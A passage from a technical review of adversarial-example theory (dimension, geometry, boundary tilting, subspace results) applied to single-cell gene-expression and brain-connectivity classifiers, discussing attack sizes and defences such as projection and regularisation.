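If an attack shifts the value of each of d genes by ε, a linear classifier's score changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This maximum equals εmd, where m is the average absolute weight, so it grows in proportion to d if m stays the same, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued.

In practice, m tends to fall as the input grows. The table compares three rules for how the weights scale. Each rule starts from 50 genes with weights of 0.141 (1/√50), and the margin is always 1. Each entry gives the smallest shift per gene that closes the margin, with the total Euclidean distance in brackets.

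| Size of each weight | 50 genes | 2,000 genes | 20,000 genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.141 (1.0) | 0.0035 (0.16) | 0.00035 (0.05) |
| Proportional to 1/√d | 0.141 (1.0) | 0.022 (1.0) | 0.0071 (1.0) |
| Proportional to 1/d | 0.141 (1.0) | 0.141 (6.3) | 0.141 (20) |

The first row shows the original argument, in which 400 times as many genes make the necessary shift 400 times smaller. But constant weights would also make the scores vary more from cell to cell, so a typical margin would not stay at 1. If the genes are independent and each has a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the scores is ‖w‖₂, which is 20 times larger with 20,000 genes than with 50. If the margin grows at the same rate, the smallest shift is 0.0071, as in the second row. In the third row, adding genes does not reduce the shift needed in each gene, and the total distance rises.

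Linear models are enough to produce the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that random noise during training gives little protection. A neural network trained on digit images with ±ε randomly added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained on clean images. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel across pixels, so the network rarely sees the combination of changes that causes errors. Adding random noise to the training data may be just as ineffective for cell-type classifiers,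 though these figures come only from digits.

### The square-root theorem

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. If their typical size did not depend on d, a unit that adds up more inputs would produce larger and larger values. Standard initialisation prevents this by making the variance of each weight inversely proportional to the unit's number of inputs, so a typical weight is proportional to 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that this choice largely determines how vulnerability grows with d, whatever the network's architecture. They assume that:

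- A ReLU, the function max(0, ·), follows every unit after the input and blocks half of the signals, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and a path through the network crosses each layer at most once.
- The weights have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights of the same unit are uncorrelated.
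- Every input reaches the output through the same pattern of connections. Fully connected networks, in which each unit reads every unit of the previous layer, meet this condition exactly.

The network that Fievet and colleagues built, with layers of 128 and 64 units, shows how the proof works. The gradient of one output with respect to one gene is a sum over the 128 × 64 = 8,192 paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights unless a ReLU blocks it. When the gradient is squared, the cross terms average to zero because the weights have random signs, so only the squares of the contributions remain. The factor of 2 in the variance makes up for the half of the signals that the ReLUs block, so the mean square of each path's contribution is 1/(d × 128 × 64). Summing over all 8,192 paths gives a mean squared gradient of 1/d, which does not depend on the layer widths.

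With d input genes, a typical entry of the gradient is about 1/√d. The squares of the entries add up to about 1, so the ℓ2 norm does not depend on d. The ℓ1 norm, which matters for an ℓ∞ attack, is the sum of the absolute values, or about d × 1/√d = √d. Going from 2,000 genes to 20,000 multiplies the ℓ1 norm by about 3.2. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights shrinking as d grows.

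The theorem gives orders of magnitude for an untrained network. Training breaks the assumption that the weights are independent and random, and the theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. The theorem also concerns the gradient of the loss, which changes when all the weights are multiplied by a constant, even though the predictions stay the same. Experiments on trained networks therefore have to count changed labels as well.

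### What training changes

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs 32 pixels per side. They enlarged the pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel, and trained a separate convolutional network for each size and each strength of adversarial training. All the networks had the same number of parameters. The PGD attack could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range.

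Without strong adversarial training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in line with √d, increasing about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. The attack also changed more labels on larger images, although accuracy on clean images was the same at every size.

An enlarged picture contains no new information, so a network could stay as robust as before by dividing each original weight equally among the copies of the pixel (third row of the table above). Ordinary training does not find this solution. In a fully connected layer, this is because copies of a pixel always have the same value during training, so their weights change by the same amount and keep their random differences from initialisation. These differences cancel on unaltered pictures, but not when an attacker gives the copies different values. Convolutional networks share weights across the picture, so this explanation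 does not apply to them exactly.

Regularisation, which penalises unwanted properties of a network during training, can remove the dependence on the input dimension d. To a first approximation, adversarial training adds a penalty proportional to the norm of the loss gradient. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened the adversarial training, the gradient grew less steeply with √d and eventually stopped growing with it. Accuracy barely fell at first, but began to drop when the dependence was nearly gone.

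Copied pixels are an artificial case, so the test was repeated by shrinking about 80,000 photographs that had 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way. However, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones, which suggests that the extra pixels carried useful information. If the same is true of genes, keeping them and regularising the network may work better than dropping them.

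In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the gradients shrank on the training pictures during training but grew on the test pictures, and the gap widened with √d. They suggest that a network tends to return to the properties it had at initialisation when it is away from its training examples. A cell-type network trained on 900 cells could be especially prone to this, but their evidence comes only from images.

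### Attacks on images at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a much larger test. They used three collections of images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the classifier has to identify the generator.

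They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, giving between 12,288 and 480,000 input values. For each collection and resolution, they trained four architectures in four ways: on clean images, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with denoising of the input. This makes 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used an ℓ2 version of PGD, tuned to find the smallest change that altered each image's label. They measured the change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per input value, and recorded the MSE that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this MSE fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side.

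As the number of input values, n, grows, the mean squared error (MSE) per pixel can fall while the total change gets larger, because the total Euclidean distance is √(n × MSE). The table gives both measures for the most robust networks.

| Collection and measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, MSE (millionths) | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| VegSeed, total distance | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
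| Food-30, MSE (millionths) | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food-30, total distance | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB, MSE (millionths) | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| ResynthDB, total distance | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The total distance rose from the smallest to the largest images in all three collections, although not steadily in VegSeed and ResynthDB. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because the same kind of network (ResNet-50 with adversarial training) was the most robust at every resolution, whereas the most robust network varied with resolution in the other collections. In Food-30, the typical change per pixel fell by more than half, while the total distance grew 2.6 times.

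The results for individual networks are more mixed. The number of input values grows 39-fold, so the total distance rises unless the MSE falls more than 39-fold. On Food-30, the distance rose for all 16 combinations of architecture and training. On ResynthDB, it fell for seven of the 16, all versions of MobileNet or ResNet-50. For MobileNet with adversarial training, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32, so this network became easier to fool by both measures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may matter more when a classifier relies on weak cues, as it must to recognise an image generator. Telling naive from memory T cells may be a similar task.

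One architecture, based on the image model CLIP, resized every image to 224 pixels per side before classifying it. The network itself therefore received the same number of inputs at every resolution. Even so, the MSE for Food-30 fell from 4.0 to 0.6 millionths when CLIP classified clean images without any defence. More weights in the first layer cannot explain this drop, but the finer detail in larger images might. (For this architecture, the conversion to total distance assumes that the attack altered the images before the resizing.)

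Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also forced the networks to give particular wrong labels. On Food-30, this raised the average MSE to 3.6 times that of an unrestricted attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400 pixels. Even the hardest label to reach took only about twice the total distance of an unrestricted attack at 400 pixels. If cell-type networks behaved similarly, an attacker could get a B cell labeled as almost any other type with a modestly larger change to the input than an unrestricted attack needs. That would fit the dimension explanation better than the similarity explanation.

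### Which norm suits gene expression

In these results, larger images need less change per pixel, which suggests they are easier to attack, but most need a greater total change, which suggests they are harder.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider it fair to compare inputs of different sizes by allowing the same maximum change per pixel, ε∞. The maximum Euclidean size of the attack, ε₂ = ε∞√d, therefore grows with the number of pixels d, and by their theorem vulnerability at initialisation grows with √d for any of the usual norms. If the maximum Euclidean size is fixed instead, the theorem gives no growth, because the ℓ2 norm of the gradient does not depend on d.

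For gene expression, it makes sense to let the attack budget grow with the number of genes, because the total measurement noise grows too. Suppose that two measurements of identical cells typically differ by 0.5 in each gene, independently of the other genes. The distance between them is then about 3.5 with 50 genes, 22 with 2,000 and 71 with 20,000, so an attack with a total distance of 1 becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the number of genes increases. Some genes are much noisier than others, so a realistic budget would also have to vary from gene to gene.

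The answer changes again if attack size is measured by the number of genes altered. In the second rule in the first table, the weights are proportional to 1/√d and the margin is 1. An attacker who can change each gene by at most 0.5 must then alter about 14 genes out of 50, 89 out of 2,000 or 283 out of 20,000 to close the margin.

The accumulation argument is therefore compatible with the results of Fievet and colleagues, who had to alter many more genes to fool their all-gene network than to fool their SVM. Those results refute only the claim that more inputs make a classifier easier to fool in every sense.

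### Why genes differ from pixels

A larger image adds many inputs but little information, because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. A new gene, however, may help to separate two cell types, which also increases the margin. Suppose that each of d genes averages 0.5 in the first type and −0.5 in the second, or the reverse, and that each weight has the correct sign and a size of 1/√d. The average cell's margin is then 0.5√d, and an attack that shifts every gene by ε reduces it by ε√d. The smallest shift that brings the average cell to the decision boundary is 0.5 per gene, regardless of the number of genes.

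If only 50 of 20,000 genes differ between the types but all weights stay the same size, the smallest shift drops to 0.5 × 50/20,000 = 0.00125. This is an extreme case, because training should reduce the weights of the other 19,950 genes. But it shows that extra genes make a classifier easier to fool when they have weight but don't add to the margin.

Theory for linear regression agrees that extra features can help or harm. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) derive conditions under which a model's error under attack grows without limit as features are added, while its ordinary test error goes to zero. This happens because the norm of the weights grows with the number of features. The training method also matters more when features greatly outnumber samples. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021)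 compares linear classifiers and finds that the gap between their margins grows with the ratio of features to samples. Fievet and colleagues' network for PBMC3k had about 15 genes per training cell.

One remedy is to select features automatically during training. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks leads to sparse models, in which many weights are exactly zero. An attacker cannot alter the model's output by changing a gene whose weight is zero. None of these three results comes from biological data.

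Rarely expressed genes are the closest equivalent to copied pixels. If a gene's value is zero in every training cell, its first-layer weights keep their random initial values unless a separate penalty shrinks them, and an attacker can exploit those weights by raising the gene's value. This is likely to happen in practice, because the Seurat tutorial keeps genes found in as few as three of 2,700 cells, and a training sample of 900 may include none of those three. This weakness differs from fitted noise because the network has learned nothing about the gene.

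The dimension argument applies mainly to attackers who can edit the processed table, where they can shift thousands of silent genes by 0.01 each. Real measurements cannot produce such small shifts because counts change only by whole molecules. In the example B cell, adding one molecule to 5% of the 12,362 silent genes would add 618 molecules, or 13% of the cell's total.

We cannot tell from existing attacks on cell classifiers how much the number of input genes matters in practice, because the networks that Sadria and colleagues attacked also differed in species, tissue and number of cell types.

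### Many small changes in brain-connectivity data

The clearest biological example of small changes adding up comes from brain scans. In *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023) used scans from 245 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, ADHD or no diagnosis. They divided each brain into 268 regions and measured the correlation in activity between each pair of regions, which gives 35,778 features per person. They then trained a linear SVM, logistic regression and a neural network to predict the diagnosis.

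Their "enhancement attack" makes the predictions look better than they should:

1. It sets aside a group of participants and trains a model on the rest.
2. It shifts the features of each person in that group slightly along the model's gradient, in the direction of the correct diagnosis.
3. It repeats this with other groups until it has altered everyone's data.

The models in step 1 share most of their training data, so their weights are similar, and the data of people with the same diagnosis shift in nearly the same direction. When Rosenblatt and colleagues trained new models on the altered data, accuracy rose from about 50% to 99% for all three types of model. Data altered for one type of model also raised the accuracy of the other two. The two linear models were as easy to manipulate as the neural network, so the effect does not require a deep or nonlinear model.

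The altered features had a correlation of about 0.99 with the originals, but this is weak evidence that the change was small. If the shifts are unrelated to the original values, a correlation of 0.99 allows a typical shift of 14% of a standard deviation in every feature. Across 35,778 features, that gives a Euclidean distance of 27 standard deviations.

In a second dataset of 1,126 people, the attack raised the SVM's accuracy at predicting self-reported sex from 79.4% to 100%. It shifted each person's data by a total length of 2. Spread over 35,778 features, that is about 0.011 per feature, roughly the difference between a correlation of 0.30 and one of 0.31. With only 50 features, a shift of the same length would be 0.28 per feature, which is much easier to see.

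Enhancement differs from the attacks on cells because it also alters the training data, so the new models learn the pattern the attacker planted. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023) found that brain-connectivity models are also vulnerable to adversarial noise designed to make their predictions worse.

Input dimension was probably only one cause of the result for diagnoses. Before the attack, the models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 47.8% for always answering "no diagnosis". The weights that guided the attack therefore contained little information about diagnosis and were probably mostly fitted noise. The large number of features let the attacker use these weights to reach near-perfect accuracy with changes too small to notice.

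## Many measured genes, few underlying dimensions

A table with 13,714 genes represents each cell as a point in 13,714 dimensions, but cells vary in fewer independent ways because genes switch on and off in groups. The Seurat tutorial uses only the first ten principal components to group the PBMC3k cells. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which real samples vary.

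Some theorists argue that adversarial perturbations follow from high-dimensional geometry, which would make them unavoidable for any classifier. Others attribute them to the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension. Training data do not constrain a network in directions where no cell varies, so the decision boundary can run close to the data in those directions.

### Why most points lie near an error

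In high dimensions, nearly all points of an evenly spread distribution lie close to any region that contains a sizable fraction of them, a property called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in 2,000 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√2,000, or 0.022. About 95% of the points therefore lie within 0.044 of the equator, whichever axis defines it. If a classifier mislabels one half of the sphere, almost every point in the other half is close to a mislabeled point.

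Smaller error regions have a similar effect. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the dimension, p is the accuracy and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The limit holds for every classifier because it depends only on how much of the sphere the errors cover.

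| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 2,000 dimensions | 20,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| One in a million | 0.213 | 0.106 | 0.034 |

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so all these distances are short. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold only doubles them.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this by training a network to distinguish points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, even though it could only move points along the sphere and so could not change their true class. With fewer than 100 dimensions, PGD found no errors.

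A simpler network shows how such accuracy can hide errors. Its score is a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates, and it classifies both spheres perfectly only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network had 325 weights outside this range but made no errors on 20 million test points. In a typical point all the squares are small, so the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards an axis whose weight is too high. Training on 50 million points gave a perfect network, so more data can remove the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to get a robust classifier for the spheres.

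The sphere's limit does not hold for real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that covered 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3, so a much more robust classifier than training produced is geometrically possible. Unlike the sphere, which extends equally in every direction, the digits vary mainly along a few directions.

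Gene tables may resemble the sphere more than images do. Much of the variance in scaled genes is counting noise, which is largely independent between genes. Suppose the noise in one cell type is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 genes. If a classifier mislabels 1% of these cells, at least half of them lie within a distance of 2.33 of a point it mislabels, equivalent to shifting each gene by only 0.05. Real counts are skewed and unequally noisy, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. Still, it suggests that geometry deserves more attention for scaled gene expression than for photographs.

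### When the inevitability bound is empty

The sphere theorem requires a classifier that makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a bound that applies even to a perfect classifier. They scale every input value to between 0 and 1, so the data lie in a cube, and consider a class whose label covers at most half of that cube. A random member of the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of another label, with probability at least

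1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The constant U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the cube. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

If the class fills the whole cube, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the bound guarantees success for 99.3% of points. With 2,000 genes, shifting each gene by 0.022 of its range covers that distance.

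The bound weakens quickly as the class fills less of the cube. If a cell type covers half of each gene's range evenly, it occupies 1/2²⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, and U is 2²⁰⁰⁰. The table gives the smallest ε at which the bound rises above zero for 2,000 genes.

| Share of each gene's range that the class fills | Total distance | Shift per gene |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 99% | 2.4 | 0.05 |
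| 90% | 8.1 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 21 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 38 | 0.86 |

For a cell type that fills half of each range, the bound guarantees nothing until the attacker can move every gene by almost half its range, which is a large change. The bound on the number of altered genes behaves similarly. With 2,000 genes, changing 103 of them is enough for 99% of points when the class fills the cube, but when the class fills half of each range, the bound guarantees nothing for fewer than 1,666 changed genes.

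Gene expression is an extreme case. If a gene is silent in every cell of a type, the class has no width along that gene's axis, so its density is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing at any distance. Shafahi and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise gives flat data some volume, and the noisy version can then be attacked. The bound then applies to the noisy cells, but U is still very large if the noise is small.

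Shafahi and colleagues' own experiments also count against dimension as the fundamental cause. When they enlarged handwritten digits by copying pixels, ordinary networks became easier to fool. But they proved that enlargement does not worsen the limit for the best possible classifier, because doubling a picture's width and height doubles both the Euclidean distance needed to fool the classifier and the length of the picture's vector of pixel values. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern. Digits with 3,136 input values were also far harder to attack than small colour photographs with 3,072. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the photographs' greater variety, which spreads each class over more of the cube.

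### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its members fit into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

The proof uses the fact that most of a high-dimensional region's volume lies near its surface. If no change of size up to ε alters the label a classifier gives a cell, that cell must lie at least ε inside the region with that label. All the robustly classified cells must therefore fit into the region's core. In 2,000 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves a core with only 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two billionths, of the ball's volume.

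Small volume alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could share the same small region, as naive and memory CD4 T cells might come close to doing. Pal and colleagues therefore added the condition that members of one class rarely fall within 2ε of the region that holds another. When both conditions hold, a classifier that gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region is robust, because changes of up to ε rarely alter a label. The theorem does not provide a general method for finding these regions from data.

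Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured whether image classes are localised. They drew a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the principal components, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume) / n

where n is the number of input values. The typical side of the box has length e^(−λ), so a larger λ means a more localised class.

| Collection | λ at 32 pixels per side | λ at 96 pixels per side | Typical side at 96 pixels |
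|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed (seeds) | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 (food) | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB (AI-generated images) | 1.28 | 2.70 | 0.07 |

With values like these, the inevitability bound is uninformative for any realistic attack, because it rises above zero only when the mean squared change per input value exceeds roughly λ/π. For seeds at 64 pixels, λ averages 1.82, so the threshold is about 0.58. The most robust seed network at that resolution failed at a mean squared change almost 900 times smaller.

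The box method needs more images per class than input values, or the box has no volume. A 96-pixel image has 27,648 input values, but the seed collection has only 300 photographs per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. These altered copies vary much less than the same number of new photographs would, so the boxes may be too small. The researchers describe this step as a numerical device and do not claim that it reproduces the true distribution.

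Much of the localisation is also unrelated to class. For seeds at 96 pixels, a box around the whole collection already has a λ of 2.31, probably because neighbouring pixels are similar in any photograph. The existence of a robust classifier also depends on the separation between classes, which the boxes do not measure. The results therefore remove a proof that robust classifiers are impossible, but do not show that they exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

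Cell data would allow a cleaner measurement. With 2,000 variable genes, the box requires just over 2,000 cells of each type, and large collections can provide that many without artificial copies.

### Tilted boundaries

If robust classifiers can exist, we need to explain why training does not find them. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) starts from the fact that a decision boundary extends beyond the data. The boundary can separate two classes correctly where samples occur and still tilt so much that it passes close to those samples in a direction in which they hardly vary.

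Suppose cells vary widely in one direction, with a variance of 1, and hardly at all in another, with a variance of one millionth. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from 10% to 90% of a right angle. Only 0.2% of the labels change, so accuracy would barely change, but the distance from a typical cell to the boundary falls by a factor of about six.

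After scaling, every gene has a variance of 1, so the low-variance directions in a gene table are combinations of genes. If two genes have a correlation of 0.98, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.2. A network can put a large positive weight on one gene and a large negative weight on the other with little effect on its predictions for ordinary cells. An attacker who raises one gene by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1 changes the difference by 0.2, a full standard deviation. Counting noise weakens correlations between genes in single-cell data, so low-variance directions should be rarer there than in data averaged over many cells.

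Tanay and Griffin used this account to argue against input dimension as the cause. As the number of inputs grows, an attacker can change the score more, but the score itself also grows. They trained linear SVMs to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 and at 200 pixels per side. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and a change of about 0.16 per pixel fooled each of them on 99% of the digits. This result is compatible with the finding that gradients of ordinary networks grow with dimension, because an SVM penalises large weights. Tanay and Griffin found that the boundary tilted to fit the training sample when the penalty was weak, but not when it was stronger. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes the tilt. All of this evidence comes from images.

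### What training never changes

Boundary tilting describes a possible result of training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that ordinary training produces something similar when the data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the first layer's weights:

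1. Each unit starts with random weights for all d inputs.
2. Gradient descent changes a unit's weights by adding multiples of the training samples.
3. Every sample lies in the subspace, so every change does too.
4. The part of the weights that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting value.

The leftover weights have no effect on the training samples, but an attacker can use them. If ℓ of the d directions lie outside the subspace and k of the m hidden units are active, then with high probability the gradient in those ℓ directions has Euclidean length at least √(kℓ/(2md)).

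This applies to small datasets of cells, because any 900 cells span at most 900 directions, however noisy they are. With 13,714 genes, at least 12,814 directions, or 93%, are free. If half the units are active, the gradient's length in these directions is at least 0.48. By the linear estimate, a cell with an output of 3 would then be about 6 from the boundary, or 0.05 per gene, compared with a typical scaled cell's length of 117. With 2,000 variable genes, at least 55% of the directions would still be free.

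A large gradient does not prove that a small attack exists, because units can switch on or off as the input changes. Melamed and colleagues proved that one exists under stricter conditions, and that a single direction works for every sample in the subspace. But with 12,814 free directions, their proof covers networks of up to about 25 hidden units, and Fievet and colleagues' network has 128 in its first layer alone. The guaranteed attack can also be large, with a length about 47 times the network's output if a quarter of the units contribute to it.

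The theorem also assumes that samples lie inside the subspace, but a new cell normally lies partly outside the span of the training cells. It further assumes plain gradient descent. Popular methods such as Adam rescale the update for each gene separately, so the updates can leave the subspace. Under either method, genes that are zero in every training cell keep their starting weights.

Melamed and colleagues derived two remedies, which are to start with smaller random weights and to add a penalty that shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.0001, the leftover weights fall to 37% of their starting size after 10,000 steps. A network trained on 900 cells in batches of 32 takes only about 2,800 steps in 100 passes through the data, which would leave those weights at 76%. Small datasets may therefore need a stronger penalty.

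They tested smaller starting weights on images of handwritten digits reduced to 32 principal components but still described by 784 pixels. With smaller weights, attacks that left the subspace spanned by those components needed larger changes, as did attacks free to go in any direction. Attacks confined to the subspace were almost as easy as before.

The theorem implies that adding training cells should make a cell classifier harder to fool until the cells span every direction, even if accuracy has already stopped improving. But free directions can't explain every successful attack. The hippocampus network that Sadria and colleagues attacked had 18,231 training cells for 3,001 genes, enough to span the whole space, and PGD still sharply reduced its accuracy. The attack budget was very large, though, and the training cells may have varied little in some directions.

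### Whether a cell could lie outside the subspace

Changes that move a cell out of the subspace are the clearest cases of real adversarial perturbations. By Pythagoras's theorem, a change at right angles to the subspace adds the same amount to the cell's squared distance from every training cell. A B cell altered in this way keeps the same nearest neighbours and is no closer to any T cell. If the classifier now labels it a T cell, the expression data do not support the new label.

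Most such profiles probably do not match the true expression of any living cell, because they break the patterns in which genes regulate each other. But measured profiles routinely fall outside the subspace of biological variation, because random sampling of molecules often detects one gene of a co-regulated pair and misses the other.

Random noise rarely moves a cell far in the direction an attacker needs. Suppose a cell's noise has a total length of 100, spread evenly over 12,814 free directions. The typical component in any one direction is 100/√12,814, or about 0.9. An attack of length 6 in one direction is nearly seven times as large, but adds less than 0.2% to the total length of the noise. Random noise would almost never produce such a large component in that direction, yet a check on the total size of the deviation would not detect it. To make this change, the attacker would still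 have to edit the processed table.

### Principal components as a defence

Many pipelines already compress gene measurements into principal components before classification. If the classifier receives only 40 components, the projection removes any change at right angles to all of them. This blocks every attack through the discarded directions, including attacks that would exploit leftover weights there.

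Projection does not remove small changes along the retained components. Suppose a component has a standard deviation of 3 and draws equally on 2,000 genes. An attacker can shift a cell by one standard deviation along it by changing each gene by about 0.07, a Euclidean distance of 3. On digits, too, attacks inside the subspace remained easy. Projection also discards minor components, which may contain most of the difference between a rare cell type and its neighbours.

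Shafahi and colleagues expect lower-dimensional inputs to help if accuracy does not fall and the classes do not become more spread out. But they note that attackers broke defences that used neural networks to compress and reconstruct images. An attacker who knows about the projection can calculate the gradient through it.

Pal and colleagues built the low-dimensional structure into the classifier. Their method reconstructs each input from a few training examples and takes a vote among those examples' labels. On handwritten digits, it guarantees that the label will stay the same under some changes that defeat randomised smoothing, a standard defence that takes a majority vote among the labels predicted for noisy copies of the input. The comparison favours their method because they confined the attack to the region where the method's guarantee holds.

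None of the cell classifier studies described earlier attacked the same network with and without projection. A direct test would be to train one network on all genes and another on principal components, attack both by changing the gene values, and measure how much of each successful perturbation lies along the leading components. If most of it lies outside them, unused dimensions are the main weakness, and projection should help. If most of it lies along them, the cause is more likely that the cell types are close together.

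## Similar cell types and the distance to the decision boundary

The CD4 T cells in PBMC3k are either naive cells, which have not yet met the antigen they recognise, or memory cells, which descend from cells that have. Both belong to one lineage and express most genes at similar levels, so any boundary a classifier draws between them lies close to both. The same is true of the dataset's two kinds of monocyte.

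Similarity between cell types is one of several reasons a cell may lie close to a decision boundary. Two types may overlap, so that some cells of one have profiles typical of the other. Training may also have put the boundary too close to one of two well-separated types. Or the classifier's score may change so steeply that a small change to the input removes a large score margin. Better training could correct a badly placed boundary or a steep score, but no classifier can fully separate types that overlap.

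### Why T cells are hard to tell apart

Annotation works best on cell types that differ greatly. *Current annotation strategies for T cell phenotyping of single-cell RNA-seq data* gives the example of B cells and T cells, which share fewer transcripts. *Enhanced interpretation of immune cell phenotype and function*, which describes an atlas of macaque immune cells, reports that broad types such as B cells and monocytes tend to be distinct and that a few marker genes usually separate them.

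Subtypes of T cell are harder to tell apart, partly because immunologists defined them by proteins on the cell's surface. Two of the traditional markers for memory cells, CD45RA and CD45RO, are the long and short forms of a single protein, as *Single‐cell insights into the role of T cells in B‐cell malignancies* explains. A table of RNA counts per gene adds the two forms together, so it lacks one of the measurements used to define the subtypes. *Enhanced annotation of CD45RA to distinguish T cell subsets in single-cell RNA-seq* uses machine learning to recover the missing information.

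How much two cell types seem to overlap also depends on the method. *Massively parallel digital transcriptional profiling of single cells* compared 68,000 blood cells with 11 reference profiles and labeled some naive CD4 T cells as CD8 T cells. Clustering the same data with Seurat separated naive CD4 from naive CD8 cells but could not cleanly separate activated cytotoxic T cells from natural killer (NK) cells.

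### Overlap, boundary placement and steepness

A simple model shows how these causes differ. Suppose two cell types differ by a fixed amount in some genes, and every gene has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses only the genes that differ and puts the boundary halfway between the two types' averages.

| Genes that differ | Difference per gene | Lowest possible error rate | Shift per gene that takes an average cell to the boundary |
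|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 13% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 2.0 | practically 0 | 1.0 |

With 20 informative genes, the types overlap enough that the best classifier mislabels 13% of cells without any attack. With 200, the overlap almost disappears, but a shift of 0.25 per gene still brings an average cell to the boundary. Accuracy on ordinary cells therefore does not show how small a shift can fool the classifier, even when the boundary is in the best possible place.

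In the third row, the boundary can be badly placed without causing many errors. If training puts it 0.25 per gene from the average of one type instead of 1.0, an attacker needs only a quarter of the shift. The classifier would still mislabel only about one cell in 5,000 of that type, an error rate that a typical test set is too small to reveal.

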